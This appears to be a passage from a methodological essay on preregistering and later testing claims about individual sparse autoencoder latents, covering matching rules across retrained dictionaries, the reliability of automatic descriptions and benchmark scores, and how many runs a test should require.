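To carry a name into a new dictionary, the registrant can deposit the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, or its activations on an archived set of texts, together with a matching rule. Peng and colleagues define recovery separately for the two cases. A dictionary recovers a feature's direction if the cosine between that direction and some latent's decoder vector is above η. It recovers the feature's activation if, for some latent j and some threshold τ,

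F1(zᵢ > 0, ẑⱼ > τ) > η

Here zᵢ is the activation of the feature, ẑⱼ is the activation of the latent, and F1 measures how well the second condition detects the first. In a registration, the old latent replaces the feature.

These definitions suit a theory about whole dictionaries, but they give a tester too much freedom. Suppose latent 5888 fires on 1,000 tokens of the archived text, and a new latent fires on the same 1,000 tokens and 1,500 others. The new latent's precision is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57. If the tester raises the firing threshold τ until the new latent fires on none of the extra tokens and 900 of the original 1,000, its F1 score rises to 0.95. It now looks like a good match, but it would still fail a registered claim that counts any value above zero as firing. The registration should fix τ at zero or require the tester to use the same threshold for matching and for the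 test.

Researchers can also use a response pattern with a model of a different width, but that model may split text into tokens differently. For example, "F.3d" might be two tokens in one model and four in the other. Comparing the highest activation in each sentence or citation avoids this problem but loses some detail.

The weakness of a response pattern is that it covers only the archived texts. If those texts contain only federal citations, a new latent could match the pattern perfectly and still fail to activate on citations to state courts. The archive should therefore cover every subgroup in the claim.

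### A written description

A description such as "contains a legal citation" doesn't require a dictionary. The registrant deposits the description, the instructions to annotators, and worked examples of difficult cases. If a language model will do the annotation, the registrant also has to deposit its exact version and prompt, because another model may label borderline cases differently.

The most developed version of this approach is HypotheSAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use it to find properties of text that predict an outcome, such as how often people click on a headline. They train an SAE on text embeddings and select latents whose activations predict the outcome. GPT-4o then writes three candidate descriptions of each selected latent, and they keep the one that best predicts when the latent fires. The final test doesn't use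 the SAE. GPT-4o-mini labels held-out texts using only the descriptions, and a regression measures whether the labels predict the outcome.

Their theoretical argument for replacing a latent with a sentence uses a separation score. Let Z be 1 if the latent fires on a text, let Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the description, and let Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The description's score is

S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|

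where E is the average. S(Z) is the same quantity for the latent. Movva and colleagues prove that the two scores differ by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

so a sufficiently faithful description predicts the outcome nearly as well as the latent does.

The guarantee is weak at realistic levels of accuracy. If precision and recall are both 0.85, and the latent and the concept each occur in 5% of texts, δ is about 0.16. One of the paper's own findings, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attract more clicks, has a separation score of the same size. A latent with that score could lose almost all of its predictive power when put into words without violating the bound, so the description needs to be tested separately.

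They ran that test on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, with 20 descriptions for each. After correction for multiple testing, 45 of the 60 descriptions significantly predicted the outcome on held-out texts, compared with 24 for the best rival method. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 were significant. This is good evidence that a description taken from a latent can predict outcomes on new text after the researchers have discarded the latent.

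It is much harder to identify a latent from its description. Four of the 15 significant descriptions of restaurant reviews are about poor behaviour by staff. A tester who received only one of them couldn't tell which latent it came from, just as "the legal-citation feature" fits more than one latent in the seed-1 dictionary. Descriptions also vary in precision. In the speeches, an annotator needs almost no discretion to apply "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'" but a great deal to apply "criticizes government policies or actions".

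In a position paper, the same five researchers argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, 2025). They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers based on SAE latents did no better than those based directly on the model's activations. In another study, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. One reason they suggest is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. They recommend annotating the data directly once a researcher has put a discovered concept into words. The annotations will reveal any cases the latent missed.

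This advice is sound for claims about text, but it doesn't cover claims about a model. By the time a researcher registers a claim about text, the concept is known, so the SAE is probably no longer the best instrument for measuring it. For claims about a model, one of the position paper's examples is a study of a language model writing a rhyming couplet. After the model finished the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers relied on activations and interventions to show that the model planned the rhyme, because annotating the poem can't show this. Annotators can also label every citation in a court opinion, but the tester still needs the activations of latent 5888 to see whether it fires on them.

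### How far to trust automatic descriptions

Registrants usually take both the description and its score from an automatic pipeline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the latent represents something the model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with randomised weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, they used Llama 3.1 70B to write a description and then judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens, a test known as fuzzing.

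In the largest, 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the test can detect the absence of structure. But a high score may reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model learned. Latents from randomised models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe accurately. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

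The gap between trained and randomised models was wider at small sizes, so a good description may be somewhat better evidence of learning in Pythia 160M than in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A registrant can check this by training an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and looking for a latent that detects citations equally well.

A description score can also be unreliable in a simpler sense, because the same latent may score very differently the next time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four parts of the pipeline for about 250 latents each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation,

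ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between latents, and σ²_within is the variance in a single latent's score from one condition to another. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, detection asks which passages activate the latent, and purity measures whether its strongest activations fall on examples of the described concept.

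| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection, but drawing new examples from the same corpus made a large difference. For every measure except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Two random sets of ten from 250 latents share an average of 0.4 latents. A researcher who registers a latent because it came top in one scoring run may therefore have picked it almost at random. The averages did not show this instability, as mean detection scores ranged only from 0.655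 to 0.688 across the four corpora.

Averaging several draws can help. If a single draw has reliability r, the standard formula for the average of m draws is

r_m = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

The detection score's r was 0.18, so averaging five draws raises its reliability above 0.5, and averaging 14 raises it to 0.75. On Apertus-8B, where r was 0.07, reaching the same levels takes 14 and 40 draws. Averaging won't help the simulation score, because the reliability of a single draw is about zero.

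A careful registrant may do better than these figures suggest. The average detection scores were not far above 0.5, the level of guessing, so many of the descriptions were probably poor. Reliability also looks low when latents differ little in true quality, even if the noise is modest. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one layer of each model and one scoring model. The score of 0.85 for latent 5888 is based on 200 passages, so if it is a simple accuracy, the standard error for that description is only about 0.025. But a new draw of examples might have produced a different description.

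Heap and colleagues' main measure was fuzzing, which was the least reliable measure when the wording changed. This weakens their result only slightly, because they compared scores across whole samples of latents, which are steadier than scores for individual latents, and they report similar curves for detection.

A registration should therefore fix the sentence and the annotation instructions, and treat the score as a reason to study the latent rather than as part of its name. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that any reported score be accompanied by the corpus, the method of sampling examples, the number of draws, the version of the model that wrote the description, and at least one measure of stability.

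### A group of latents

Some concepts need more than one latent. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) gives an example from physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations such as those for heat flow. The solution can be positive or negative, but an SAE latent's activation can't go below zero, so representing both signs takes at least two latents, one for each.

For each physical quantity, Patil and colleagues paired the most positively correlated latent with the most negatively correlated one. The pair explained 51% of the quantity's variance on average, compared with 42% for the first latent alone. Random pairs explained less than the first latent alone, but they are a weak control because they replace both latents. Adding any second latent to a least-squares regression can't worsen its fit to the same data. A registrant who names a group of latents should compare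 each added latent with randomly chosen additions to the same starting group, on data not used to fit the regression.

The simplest way to register a group is to list its members and a rule for combining them, such as "at least one fires". The choice of rule can change whether the claim is true. Under this rule, three latents that each fire on 2% of sentences without citations could together fire on as many as 6%, above the example claim's limit of 5%. The three legal-text latents from the seed-1 dictionary would probably exceed the limit by much more, because latent 21463 responds to definite articles.

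If the latents keep changing while their subspace returns, the registrant can deposit the subspace instead. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are r perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the old group's decoder vectors, and let Q′ be the same for a new group. Their overlap is

(1/r) ‖QᵀQ′‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces it averages r/d, or about 0.004 for three latents in 768 dimensions, if nobody has searched for the best three.

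A subspace has no single activation value, so a claim about when it fires also needs a rule for deciding that, such as whether a fixed weighted sum of the activation's coordinates in the subspace exceeds a threshold. The registrant has to deposit the weights too, because a tester who fits new ones to the court opinions would be training a citation detector, and its success would not confirm a prediction made in advance.

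### An effect on the model

A registrant can also name a feature by what happens when a tester removes it. Patil and colleagues write the intervention as

h′ = h − α zₖ dₖ

where h is the activation vector, zₖ and dₖ are the latent's activation and decoder vector, and α sets how much of its contribution to remove. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs for each network. Latents in SAEs trained on the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, and only 1–2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Yet Patil and colleagues report that the concentration of the effects was stable, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary. If so, an effect could serve as a name when the latent itself doesn't return.

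The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The reported stability is between networks trained from different seeds, not between SAEs trained on the same network. The published algorithm applies the intervention only to latents from the first of the three SAEs, so it doesn't compare effects between the dictionaries whose latents failed to match.

The paper gives a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in the table it refers to range from 0.11 to 0.33. The table may include variation between physical quantities as well as between networks, but it doesn't support the smaller figure.

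A more basic problem follows from the formula. The network's output is a linear function of h, so removing a latent changes the output by

Δu = α zₖ (W_out dₖ)

where W_out is the output weight matrix. The part in brackets is the same at every point in space and time, so the change is largest exactly where the latent fires most strongly. Patil and colleagues measure the fraction of the domain that contains 80% of the change, which averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components. But in this design, that is just a measure of how concentrated the latent's firing is. Sparse latents have a built-in advantage over principal components, which are usually active nearly everywhere.

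The study also included a sensible control, comparing the chosen latents with others of similar average activation. Under its definition, a negative difference means that the chosen latent has the more concentrated effect. The difference was negative for only two of the six equations, although the text treats positive values as favourable. The study therefore leaves open whether the same effects recur across training runs when the latents do not. Li's image-model experiments, described earlier, are a better guide because they compared effects between SAE seeds directly and showed that many matched pairs failed the comparison.

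In a language model, an intervention at a middle layer passes through further nonlinear layers, so its effect can reveal more than where the latent fires. To name latent 5888 by this effect, the registrant would deposit a set of prompts that stop partway through a citation, the intervention code, the control latents, and the smallest drop in the correct next token's probability that counts as an effect. The code must specify details that a formula can omit. For example, Patil and colleagues trained their SAEs on rescaled activations, but their formula doesn't show how they returned to the original scale.

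An effect on word probabilities can be compared between models of different widths, so in principle it can still identify a feature after a change of model. But the tester has to find the latent that causes the effect. Trying all 32,768 would take nine hours at about one second per latent, which is roughly what Li reported for one setting. The largest effect among so many latents will be partly due to luck, so the tester should choose the latent on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

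This kind of name can also lead to both false matches and missed matches. Removing either of two latents that fire on different things may cause the same drop on the chosen prompts. And if several latents contribute to the same effect, removing one may change little even though the model still represents the feature.

### The six names compared

| Name | Deposit | After SAE retraining | On a new model | Main way it fails |
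|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in an archived file | Weights, code, hash | Number has no meaning in the new file | Only if activations keep their coordinates | The claim covers one detector |
| Direction | Encoder and decoder vectors, matching rule | If a close match exists | Only if activations keep their coordinates | The direction changes although the firing pattern returns |
| Response pattern | Texts, activations, agreement rule | If a latent responds alike | Yes, after aligning the texts | Latents agree on the archive and differ elsewhere |
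| Written description | Sentence, instructions, examples, annotator version | Yes, since it needs no dictionary | Yes | It fits several latents, or none |
| Group or subspace | Members or basis, combining rule, readout | If the group or subspace returns | Only if activations keep their coordinates | A large group can fit almost anything |
| Effect | Prompts, intervention code, outcome, controls | If a latent has the same effect | Yes, if the outputs are comparable | Other latents cause the effect or compensate for its loss |

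### A model paragraph

The names work best together, provided the registration uses each for a separate purpose. In the wording below, the archived number identifies the original latent, that latent's direction selects a single candidate in each new dictionary, and the response pattern determines whether the candidate counts. The written description defines "citation" for the annotators but is not used to choose a latent.

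The thresholds are illustrative. The correlation threshold of 0.7 suits a claim about at least half of citations, because a new latent that kept half of the old one's energy and fired nowhere else would correlate with it at about 0.71. A registrant should check the other published seeds before committing to the second part.

> This claim concerns latent 5888 of the seed-1 dictionary that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia 160M. The attached sheet gives the model version, the layer, and the hash of every archived file. We count the latent as firing when its value is above zero after the dictionary's activation function. A legal citation is an abbreviated reference to a case, statute or regulation, including short forms such as "Id. at 45". Annotators will follow the attached instructions and will not see any activations. We predict that latent 5888 will fire somewhere in at least half of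 the citations in the new opinions, and in at most one in twenty sentences without a citation. We will also test five dictionaries trained by the attached recipe, with new seeds for the weights and the data order. In each, the only candidate counterpart is the latent whose decoder vector has the highest signed cosine with that of latent 5888. It is a counterpart if that cosine is at least 0.7 and the two latents' activations correlate at 0.7 or higher on the archived reference text, which contains none of the new opinions. We make the same prediction for every counterpart. If the candidate does not qualify, we will record "no counterpart" for that dictionary and will not substitute another latent. We do not claim that Pythia uses any of these latents.

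## Running the later test and reading its result

The model paragraph defines what counts as a counterpart of latent 5888, but a registration needs three more rules. It must state how many of the five new dictionaries must contain a counterpart and what happens to the claim when a dictionary has none. It must also require the tester to choose the counterparts before looking at activations on the new opinions. Without these rules, the tester will make the choices after seeing the outcome.

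### The order of work

Before anyone trains the new dictionaries, the registrant deposits the plan, the original weights, the matching code and the reference text in a public registry. The deposit should also list the seeds for the new runs, so that a tester can't train extra dictionaries and leave some out.

The tester then trains the dictionaries and checks that each run worked. Training can diverge or leave most latents dead, so the plan needs limits on reconstruction error and on the share of dead latents, with reserve seeds to replace any run that exceeds them. These limits can't refer to latent 5888, because if the tester discarded dictionaries that lacked a counterpart to it, all the remaining dictionaries would have one.

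Matching comes next and uses only the archived reference text. For each dictionary, the tester records the candidate's number, its decoder cosine, its activation correlation and whether it qualifies, and adds this list to the registry before running any new opinion through the model. Otherwise, a tester who saw that a candidate fires on nearly every new citation would be tempted to find a reason to qualify it even if its correlation of 0.69 were too low.

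The test should start with the frozen latent, because it acts as a control. If latent 5888 fires on only 30% of the new citations, the claim has failed for the original detector, and a low rate in a counterpart is not evidence about the effect of retraining.

The plan also has to allow for sampling error. "At least half of the citations" could refer to the observed share or to the lower end of a confidence interval. With a one-sided 95% bound, a latent that truly fires on 60% of citations has an 80% chance of passing if about 150 citations are tested. That holds only if the citations are independent, but citations in the same opinion tend to resemble each other. With 20 citations per opinion and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the tester needs about 440 citations. If the interval includes one half, the test is inconclusive, and the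 plan should specify how to count that result.

Finally, the tester reports every departure from the plan. Søgaard and colleagues use a dialogue to discuss a difficult case, in which the data point to a different hypothesis. Their sceptic imagines two researchers who expect one technique to do better but find that another does. Ann publishes the result as if she had predicted it, while Bob tries new datasets until the technique he prefers does better. The sceptic argues that freedom to change the hypothesis keeps people from behaving like Bob. The other philosopher replies that Ann only has to relabel her work as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should allow such relabelling.

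The same solution works for latents. If the counterparts fire only on citations to statutes, the tester can report that as an exploratory finding and register it for the next batch of opinions. One of the paper's reviewers suggested requiring researchers to report the registered result before they register an alternative. That seems especially useful here, because a second test takes so little work that people could easily omit the failed first one.

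### Four results for one dictionary

The registration contains two claims, that latent 5888 returns and that its counterparts fire on citations. A single new dictionary can provide different evidence about each.

| Result | Claim about firing | Claim about returning |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart found, effect present | Supports it | Supports it |
| Counterpart found, effect absent | Counts against it | Supports it |
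| No counterpart found | Usually no evidence | Counts against it |
| Several candidates qualify | Depends on the registered rule | Supports it |

A missing counterpart usually says nothing about firing because it would be about as likely whether the claim were true or false. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(not found | claim true) / P(not found | claim false)

Whether a run produces a counterpart depends on its seed and recipe, not on the opinions that courts publish afterwards. If 15% of runs lack a counterpart in either case, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

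A strict matching rule can hide evidence against a claim. The model paragraph requires a candidate to have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the old latent on the reference text. In the invented count of absorbed citations given earlier, the new latent kept its direction, but its recall fell from 92% to 36% and its correlation with the old latent was about 0.65. Under the rule, the tester would record "no counterpart", although this is the kind of failure the test should reveal. The tester should separately list candidates that pass on direction but fail on correlation, and report how often they fire on the new citations.

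The registration has to state in advance how a missing counterpart counts. Suppose four dictionaries contain a counterpart that passes the test and the fifth has none. A supporter could accurately report that all four counterparts passed, and a critic could accurately report a failure in one dictionary out of five. Separate verdicts on whether a counterpart exists and whether it fires as predicted avoid this dispute, as long as the registration treats the claim about firing as undefined when too few dictionaries contain a counterpart.

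Several candidates can qualify if a new dictionary has near-duplicates or if two latents have divided the old one's role. If two latents never fire on the same token, the squares of their activation cosines with the old latent can't add up to more than 1. Since 0.7² is 0.49, two latents that both reach 0.7 must either fire together on some tokens or split the old latent's total squared activation almost evenly. With an even split, each might fire on about 46% of citations and fail the test, although together they cover 92%.

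The model paragraph calls for testing only the candidate with the highest decoder cosine. This is reasonable, because accepting a pass from any qualifying latent would give the claim several chances to pass when the dictionary contains several such latents. The tester should still report the other candidates.

### How many new runs to require

The registrant can estimate the reappearance probability p from exploratory runs to judge how hard it will be for the return claim to pass. In an invented example (not latent 5888's record), a latent returned in 17 of 20 such runs. The estimate is 0.85, but the exact 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.97.

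If the registration requires a match in at least four of five new runs, the chance of success is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This probability is 84% if p is 0.85 and 37% if p is 0.62. A registrant who quotes only the 84% treats an estimate of p from 20 runs as exact. If all values of p were equally likely before the exploratory runs, averaging over the remaining uncertainty in p gives about 76%.

The table compares several requirements. The last column shows how easily a latent with a mediocre record would pass, using 0.42, the share of latents with a counterpart in Paulo and Belrose's first pair of dictionaries.

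| Matches required | p = 0.85 | p = 0.62 | p = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 85% | 62% | 42% |
| 3 of 5 | 97% | 72% | 35% |
| 4 of 5 | 84% | 37% | 10% |
| 8 of 10 | 82% | 20% | 2% |

Requiring success in three of five runs makes the test easy for the registrant to pass, but more than a third of mediocre latents would pass too. Requiring eight of ten separates good latents from mediocre ones much better, but takes twice as much training. Four of five is a fair compromise if ten runs are too many.

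A single new run is a poor test of both claims together. Suppose the firing test has the usual 80% power, meaning it detects a true effect 80% of the time. If the latent is fairly stable, with p at 0.85, a true claim passes only 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the time. If p is 0.62, it passes about half the time.

More runs don't help if the registration combines the two claims carelessly. If at least four of five dictionaries must contain a counterpart that also passes the firing test, a true claim succeeds only 49% of the time, assuming independent runs. Requiring every counterpart to pass is also too strict, since five counterparts tested at 80% power all pass only 33% of the time. Allowing one failure raises this to 74%, and also increasing the power of each test to 95% raises it to 98%. These figures are only a guide, because all five dictionaries are tested on the same opinions and their results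 will be correlated.

A registrant could therefore add this to the model paragraph:

> We will report two verdicts. The return claim holds if at least four of the five dictionaries contain a counterpart. The firing claim is undefined if fewer than three dictionaries contain a counterpart. Otherwise, it holds if at most one counterpart misses either threshold. Dictionaries without a counterpart do not count for or against it. If other latents also qualify, we will report their firing rates, but these will not affect either verdict.

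### Choosing among many latents, seeds and thresholds

Testing all 32,768 latents in a dictionary at the 5% level would produce about 1,640 false positives if none were related to the outcome. A registrant who chose latent 5888 on old text and tests it alone on new text doesn't have to correct for the other 32,767. But anyone who registers 20 latents has to correct for 20 tests, for example by testing each at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' paper warns that preregistration loses its benefit if researchers may register too many hypotheses.

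Trying several seeds or thresholds raises the chance of finding a match. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.42 will match in at least one of five runs 93% of the time, so a report that mentions only the successful run is nearly worthless. If a tester can also choose among three cosine thresholds, there are 15 ways to succeed. If each had a 5% false-positive rate and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%. The real figure would be lower because the results are correlated, but still far above 5%.

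When the aim is to find good candidates, a registrant may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations that has the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the outcome. The method has four steps:

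1. Generate a knockoff for every latent.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the outcome from the latents and knockoffs together, with an L1 penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients towards zero.
3. For each latent j, compute W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is its coefficient and β̃_j is its knockoff's.
4. Select the latents with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate q.

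The last step works because an irrelevant latent is as likely to score lower than its knockoff as higher, so the number of latents far below zero estimates the number of irrelevant latents equally far above zero.

Enkhbayar applied the method to positive and negative film reviews, using a public SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents, using 4,096 sentences and a target rate of 10%. The formula in step 4 implies that at most 11 latents fell below −τ.

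The guarantee requires knockoffs that follow the true joint distribution of the activations, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian approximation. That approximation is doubtful because SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The guarantee also concerns an average over repetitions, so the true share of false positives among the 129 could be higher than the 10% maximum that Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report.

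Enkhbayar's method limits false positives, so it can miss real effects, especially when several latents carry the same information. The results therefore don't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents analyzed are noise or spurious correlations. The analysis excluded the dictionary's remaining 32,256 latents. The only accuracy figure, 77.4%, was measured on the sentences used to fit the regression, and the study covers one dictionary at one layer.

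The biggest gap for a registrant is that Enkhbayar didn't repeat the selection across SAE seeds, so the 129 latents may not reappear in another run. A registrant can use knockoffs to shortlist latents, check how likely each one is to reappear, and then test the remaining ones on new text.

### Benchmark scores as outcomes

Some registrations will concern a whole dictionary, such as a prediction that one training method gives better latents than another. The obvious outcomes are the scores in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found large differences in quality.

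He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
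|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Both probing metrics measure how well a classifier recognises a concept from a few latents. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester removes the latents tied to gender. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one class and checks whether the classifiers for other classes stay as accurate as before.

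SCR and TPP scores also fell as the SAE trained when the tester removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, SCR correlated negatively with true quality when the tester removed many latents. Chanin recommends against using either metric to evaluate SAEs, and his evidence is strong enough that a registrant who uses one as a primary outcome should have to justify it.

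The other metrics can't reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one nested SAE design, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, including SCR with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored best for each seed. The reliable differences in the table therefore aren't enough to compare training methods, because they don't account for variation between training runs. A registrant should train several SAEs per method and fix every setting of the metric.

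The most reliable metric was sae-probes, which covers 113 datasets, compared with five in the original version. It would also be a good check that a new dictionary has trained properly. None of these scores can test a claim about latent 5888, because each score measures a whole dictionary.

### Bars set in advance

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) called for this kind of test before the studies that have since tried it. They asked interpretability researchers to adopt "severe tests", an idea from the philosophy of science. A test is severe if it would probably expose a false hypothesis. They want researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and to try the method on systems whose design they already know. At a minimum, a prediction should differ from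 what an untrained model would give.

Before the real test, a registrant can run the whole procedure on an unrelated latent as a decoy. For example, if the tester starts from a punctuation latent and the claim about legal citations still passes, the procedure is too lenient.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studies a small network, with about 104,000 parameters, that tracks nested brackets. Before analysing the network, McCann set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of it. The explanation had to come within a fixed distance of the network's outputs and of its weights, and predict the effects of two kinds of intervention with a correlation above 0.99.

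The network missed the output bar, with an error of 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ against a limit of 10⁻⁴. It passed the other three, but McCann acknowledges that it couldn't have failed them, so those bars tested nothing despite looking strict. The "explanation" was the trained network itself, rewritten and annotated, so its weights matched automatically. For the interventions, the original plan was to predict the effects with attribution patching, but the correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 over five training seeds. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, and the correlations rose above 0.999.

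McCann reports the replacement openly and treats only the comparisons between separately trained networks as real tests of these three bars. In those comparisons, all four pairs failed to meet the weight bar, and the intervention correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. But McCann also calls a change in the training penalty the one deviation from the original plan, even though other parts of the paper describe the new prediction method, a different kind of explanation and a tenfold cut in the number of test samples. Listing all the deviations in one place would have prevented this inconsistency.

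One strength is the decoy network, which McCann made by damaging the part that reports bracket depth. Its output error was nearly a thousand times higher than the real network's, so the output bar can detect at least one kind of wrong explanation.

Bars are also no check on results they don't cover. McCann's main finding is that separately trained Pythia-70M models represent text in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. Yet SAEs trained on those models had decoder vectors that matched with an average cosine above 0.9. The formula given earlier puts the best match among 4,096 latents at a cosine of about 0.18 after a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The simplest explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little during training, in which case the high cosines are not evidence about the models.

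McCann calls the thresholds "pre-registered". In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says they were set before there were any results and links to a code repository. Neither the paper nor the post names a public registry, so readers have to trust McCann's account of the timing.

The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' study of absorption, whose registered prediction failed. Their plan is a supplementary file with a revision number and four dated amendments, a much better record than most papers provide. One amendment replaced Gemma 2 2B with Pythia-160M because Gemma required someone to accept a licence manually, and another changed the measure of absorption. They state that every amendment came before the measurements it affected.

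They also report how many word families their exclusion rules removed from the second, successful test. Of 80 new families, 75 remained at one layer and 41 at the other, so the stronger of their two correlations (−0.914) comes from about half the sample. Readers need these counts even though the exclusion rules were fixed in advance.

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* gives a smaller example from research that breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. The plan named one similarity measure as the primary method and predicted that it would recover known mechanisms better than a measure of which parts are active together, but the second measure recovered them better.

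None of these studies registered a claim about a named SAE latent. Zhang and colleagues' prediction covered 50 families of words, and Richards's covered planes spanned by pairs of latents. A brief search of preprints found no registered study that names a latent and tests it later, in either a frozen dictionary or a retrained one. Such a study may well exist, because the search did not cover the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, where a registration can exist without a paper.
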